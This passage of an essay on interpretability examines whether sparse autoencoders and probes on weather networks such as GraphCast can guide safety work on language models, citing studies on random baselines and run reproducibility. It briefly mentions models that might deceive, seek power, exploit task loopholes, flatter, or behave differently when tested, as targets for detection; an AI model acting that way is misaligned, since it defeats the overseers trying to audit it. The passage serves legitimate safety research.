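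The autoencoders found mainly the most common features. The true features' frequencies ranged from about 6% of samples down to three in a million, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the best autoencoder had found the most common 43%, its cutoff would have been about one sample in 1,100. Tropical cyclones cover only about one GraphCast node in 10,000. MacMillan and Ouellette found a cyclone feature anyway, perhaps because cyclones change the hidden state strongly, but a rare feature with a weaker effect could easily be missing from their dictionary. This matters for safety because the behaviour that researchers most want to detect may also be rare.

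### Untrained networks

Three precautions from the weather studies should also apply to other networks: comparing the trained network with an untrained one, training the autoencoder more than once, and checking interventions against independent knowledge. None requires equations for the whole domain, and recent work on language models supports each.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. Another language model described each feature the autoencoders found, based on examples, then used its description to predict where the feature would be active. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. A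 high score therefore does not show that the network learned the feature.

However, features in deeper layers of the trained networks responded to a wider variety of words, while those in the random networks still mostly responded to one or a few. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on chess in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. The result of the comparison can apparently differ between domains, so researchers would still need to repeat it on a language model after a good result in weather.

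Korznikov and colleagues instead randomised the autoencoder, keeping some of its parts at or near their random starting values, and tested it on the hidden states of real language models. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's output. The standard scores are too easy to achieve, although one of the most successful versions was only partly random. Each of its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, which left room for a learned component of up to 0.6 of the direction's length.

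Vafa and colleagues' experiments on Othello show how comparison with an untrained network can change the interpretation of a result. They trained a transformer on 20 million games, after which its preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time. They then assigned random labels to board positions, trained the network on 100 examples and checked whether it gave the same label to different orders of moves that led to the same board. It scored 0.703, about the same as the 0.708 scored by a transformer that had not been trained on Othello games. Without that comparison, 0.703 might have looked like moderate success.

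Despite this result, the trained transformer still seems to have learned something about the board. When both networks learned to identify which colour had more pieces, the trained one was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the trained transformer tracked enough of the board to determine which moves were legal, and often treated boards with the same legal moves alike.

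### Repeated runs of the autoencoder

Liu and colleagues got noticeably different cyclone features from separate autoencoders trained on the same layer of GraphCast, and the same problem is well documented in language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that when autoencoders with about 131,000 features were trained on Llama 3 8B from different random starting values, only 30% of the features were common to different runs.

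Features seem to match less often across runs when dictionaries are larger. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features matched across two runs with 512 features, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. The 4,096-feature setting also had the same limit of 32 active features as the GraphCast autoencoders, so their dictionary size was fairly favourable for agreement between runs. Researchers who need millions of features for a large language model will probably see more disagreement.

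Knowing the equations does not remove the problem either. *PhysSAE* (2026) applies autoencoders to physics-informed networks, which are trained to satisfy a given equation. Features from different runs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, even when matched as closely as possible.

Some features can be meaningful even when runs disagree. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, an early language model, for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features returned nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did. Removing features from this smaller group had little effect on GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for those features being active less often.

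The features that rarely returned still lay in much the same region of the hidden state in every run. Two surveyors can similarly describe the same field with differently angled axes, neither pair being the correct one. Researchers could strengthen the Ida experiment on GraphCast by finding the region shared by the cyclone features from several runs, then changing the hidden state within it. If the storm responded the same way whichever run supplied the axes, the result would no longer depend on one autoencoder.

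### Interventions and independent checks

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, give a simple example of why a probe is not enough. They trained a small network to predict a pendulum's next state from its current one, and a probe could read the pendulum's energy perfectly from the hidden state. They then replaced the energy reading from one state with that from another and let the network finish its prediction. If the network used the energy reading, its output should have changed with the replacement. The correlation between the two changes was −0.01, so the network apparently did not use the direction that the probe read.

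This makes sense, because angle and speed are enough to predict a pendulum's next state. When Liao and Cao used the same hidden states to train a new output that depended on the energy, the correlation rose to 0.97. They also acknowledge that changing one direction can underestimate how much a network uses a piece of information, since the network may store it in several places. The same could be true of sea ice in GraphCast.

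An intervention also needs a check that is independent of the method. The partly random autoencoders changed language models' output about as precisely as trained ones did, so a successful change does not show that the feature is named correctly. Gradient wind balance provided part of that check in the Ida experiment, and language models need an equivalent.

### The idea in AI safety

Using weather as a test case resembles two older proposals. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), the researcher Ajeya Cotra argued that safety researchers should practise on models that could already outperform some people at particular tasks. For example, a language model might have more medical knowledge than its users, yet not give them the best medical advice it could. Cotra suggested letting people without medical training try to get good advice from the model, and bringing in doctors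 only to judge the results.

Cotra was mainly concerned with getting a model to use its abilities for its users, whereas a weather network's training already rewards accurate forecasts. Interpretability researchers could still borrow the design by having people with no training in meteorology try to explain GraphCast's features and having meteorologists grade the explanations afterwards. So far, researchers have usually looked for concepts they already knew, such as cyclones, and they would not have that help in a domain that nobody understands.

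The other proposal is Chris Olah's idea of "microscope AI", which Evan Hubinger described in 2019. Developers would train a network to predict something, study what it had learned, and use that knowledge themselves instead of letting the network act. A weather network suits the idea because it only makes forecasts. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts came closer to doing this than anyone has in meteorology, where no one has yet taught forecasters a new idea this way.

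In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, explains why developers want such methods for much more powerful systems. He argues that developers do not know precisely why their models make the choices they do, because training shapes the models without anyone designing their internal steps. This makes harmful behaviour hard to predict or rule out. A model might learn to deceive people or seek power, and watching its behaviour is an unreliable test for deception, just as asking people whether they are terrorists is an unreliable way to find terrorists.

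Amodei also argues that developers could block attempts to extract dangerous knowledge more systematically if they could see what a model had learned, and he notes that some uses, such as mortgage decisions, legally require an explanation. His long-term aim is something like a brain scan that would detect a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie, before a company released it. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

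Ordinary testing cannot reveal every mistake a network might make, because nobody can try every possible input. Kästner and Crook illustrate this with CLIP, a network that matches images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Researchers then found parts of the network that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and made it possible to predict others. Such an explanation would be valuable for a powerful AI system if it were correct.

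### Objections to the comparison

Weather networks have no goals, do not use language and cannot recognise that someone is testing them, so researchers cannot use them to practise finding deception. A method that correctly identifies a cyclone in a weather network could still fail to detect a lie in another system. This limits what a method's success on weather networks can show. Its failures are more informative, because if it misinterprets a network that cannot deceive, there is little reason to trust it on a system that might.

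Developers need other exercises to learn about success. Amodei describes one in which a group at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and other groups tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. This test uses a language model and has a known answer. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that developed during ordinary training, especially if the model has also learned to behave differently when it is being tested.

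A second objection is that weather is an easier case because its features can be drawn on a map. Researchers can see at once whether a feature follows a hurricane, but they have no such map for an intention to mislead. This does make weather easier, but more so for some phenomena than others. MacMillan and Ouellette's features matched cyclones far better than atmospheric blocking, which is defined partly by how long it lasts. Researchers could use harder cases like blocking to see how quickly a method gets worse as its target becomes less tied to a location, since a method that works only for things with a clear location would be a poor choice for studying intentions.

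A weather network may agree with human physics only because its training data, ERA5, already contain that physics. Language models have a similar problem because they learn from text that people wrote. A feature that matches a human concept may reflect the text and reveal little about how the model works. On this point, weather networks are a fairly good guide to language models but a worse guide to systems that learn mainly by trial and error, as AlphaZero did, because the concepts those systems learn need not resemble human ones. Comparing networks trained on ERA5 with networks trained only on observations would help show how much of the agreement comes from the data.

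The number of features is also a concern. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model from 2024, and thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts. GraphCast's dictionary had 4,096 entries. Nobody can inspect 30 million features one by one, so developers use AI systems to describe them. Heap and colleagues found that such automatic descriptions work about as well on random networks as on trained ones. Weather researchers could test automatic descriptions of GraphCast's features against storm catalogues and physical laws, which would reveal many of the mistakes.

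### What can replace the equations

Experts in many fields know some things that a correct answer must satisfy, even if they cannot calculate the answer. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, shows how far one such constraint can go. Bao trained a network called DreamerV3 on videos of a swinging pendulum, without telling it the angle, speed or energy. A computer then searched the hidden states for any quantity that stayed constant during each swing but differed from one swing to another. It scored each candidate by

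ratio = average variance within a swing ÷ total variance

which is 0 for a perfectly conserved quantity.

In each of three separately trained networks, the search found a quantity whose correlation with the pendulum's energy was between 0.967 and 0.975. The correlation alone would be weak evidence, because it reached 0.908 in one untrained network. Bao therefore also trained networks on damped pendulums, which gradually lose energy. The same search found nothing comparable in those networks, so the search does not produce a conserved quantity from every network.

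Bao also tested whether the quantity mattered. When the networks continued a video on their own, the quantity slowly drifted. Holding it closer to its starting value reduced the error by about 3% in all three networks, whereas holding random quantities constant usually made the error much larger. The result was less clear in one network, where 3 of 20 random constraints worked better. Bao also had to know from physics that it made sense to look for a conserved quantity.

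Other fields have similar constraints that can be used to test feature labels. Renaming the variables in a computer program does not change what it does, so a feature that supposedly marks a security flaw should stay active after the renaming. Gu and Last used the same reasoning when they shifted the weather around the globe and found features that did not move with it. Such a test can expose a wrong label, but many wrong labels would also pass it.

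Researchers can also use an explanation to predict the result of an experiment before they run it. Amodei describes a circuit that a language model uses to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps to activate one for Austin. If this account is right, replacing the Texas feature with the one for California should make the model answer Sacramento. The other states' capitals are known, so researchers could test dozens of replacements that were not used to find the circuit. For a protein network, a laboratory could measure whether a mutation has the effect that the explanation predicts.

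Even where no atlas exists, researchers can test an explanation of a network against how the network responds. They could predict how a change inside a model that writes software will alter its next program, then check the program. This tests the explanation, but establishing that the network is right about the world requires outside evidence.

Agreement between independently trained networks is a weaker substitute. Bao's experiment was more convincing because the trained networks gave nearly the same result while the untrained ones varied widely. But GraphCast and Aurora may resemble each other because both learned from ERA5, and language models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. The orbit networks with short and long memories both predicted planetary motion well, although force was easier to read from one and the shape of the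 ellipse from the other. Agreement between networks with different designs and training data would be better evidence, but only if their untrained versions agreed much less.

Developers who control the training data can also remove the thing they are studying from it. Bao did this by training on damped pendulums, and Sun and colleagues did it by taking strong cyclones out of ERA5. A developer who thinks a feature represents flattery could train two small language models, one on ordinary text and one on text without flattery, and check whether the feature appears only in the first. The test needs no equations, but the developer must be able to recognise flattery in the data. Training the largest models twice would be very expensive, so the test would usually have to rely on smaller ones.
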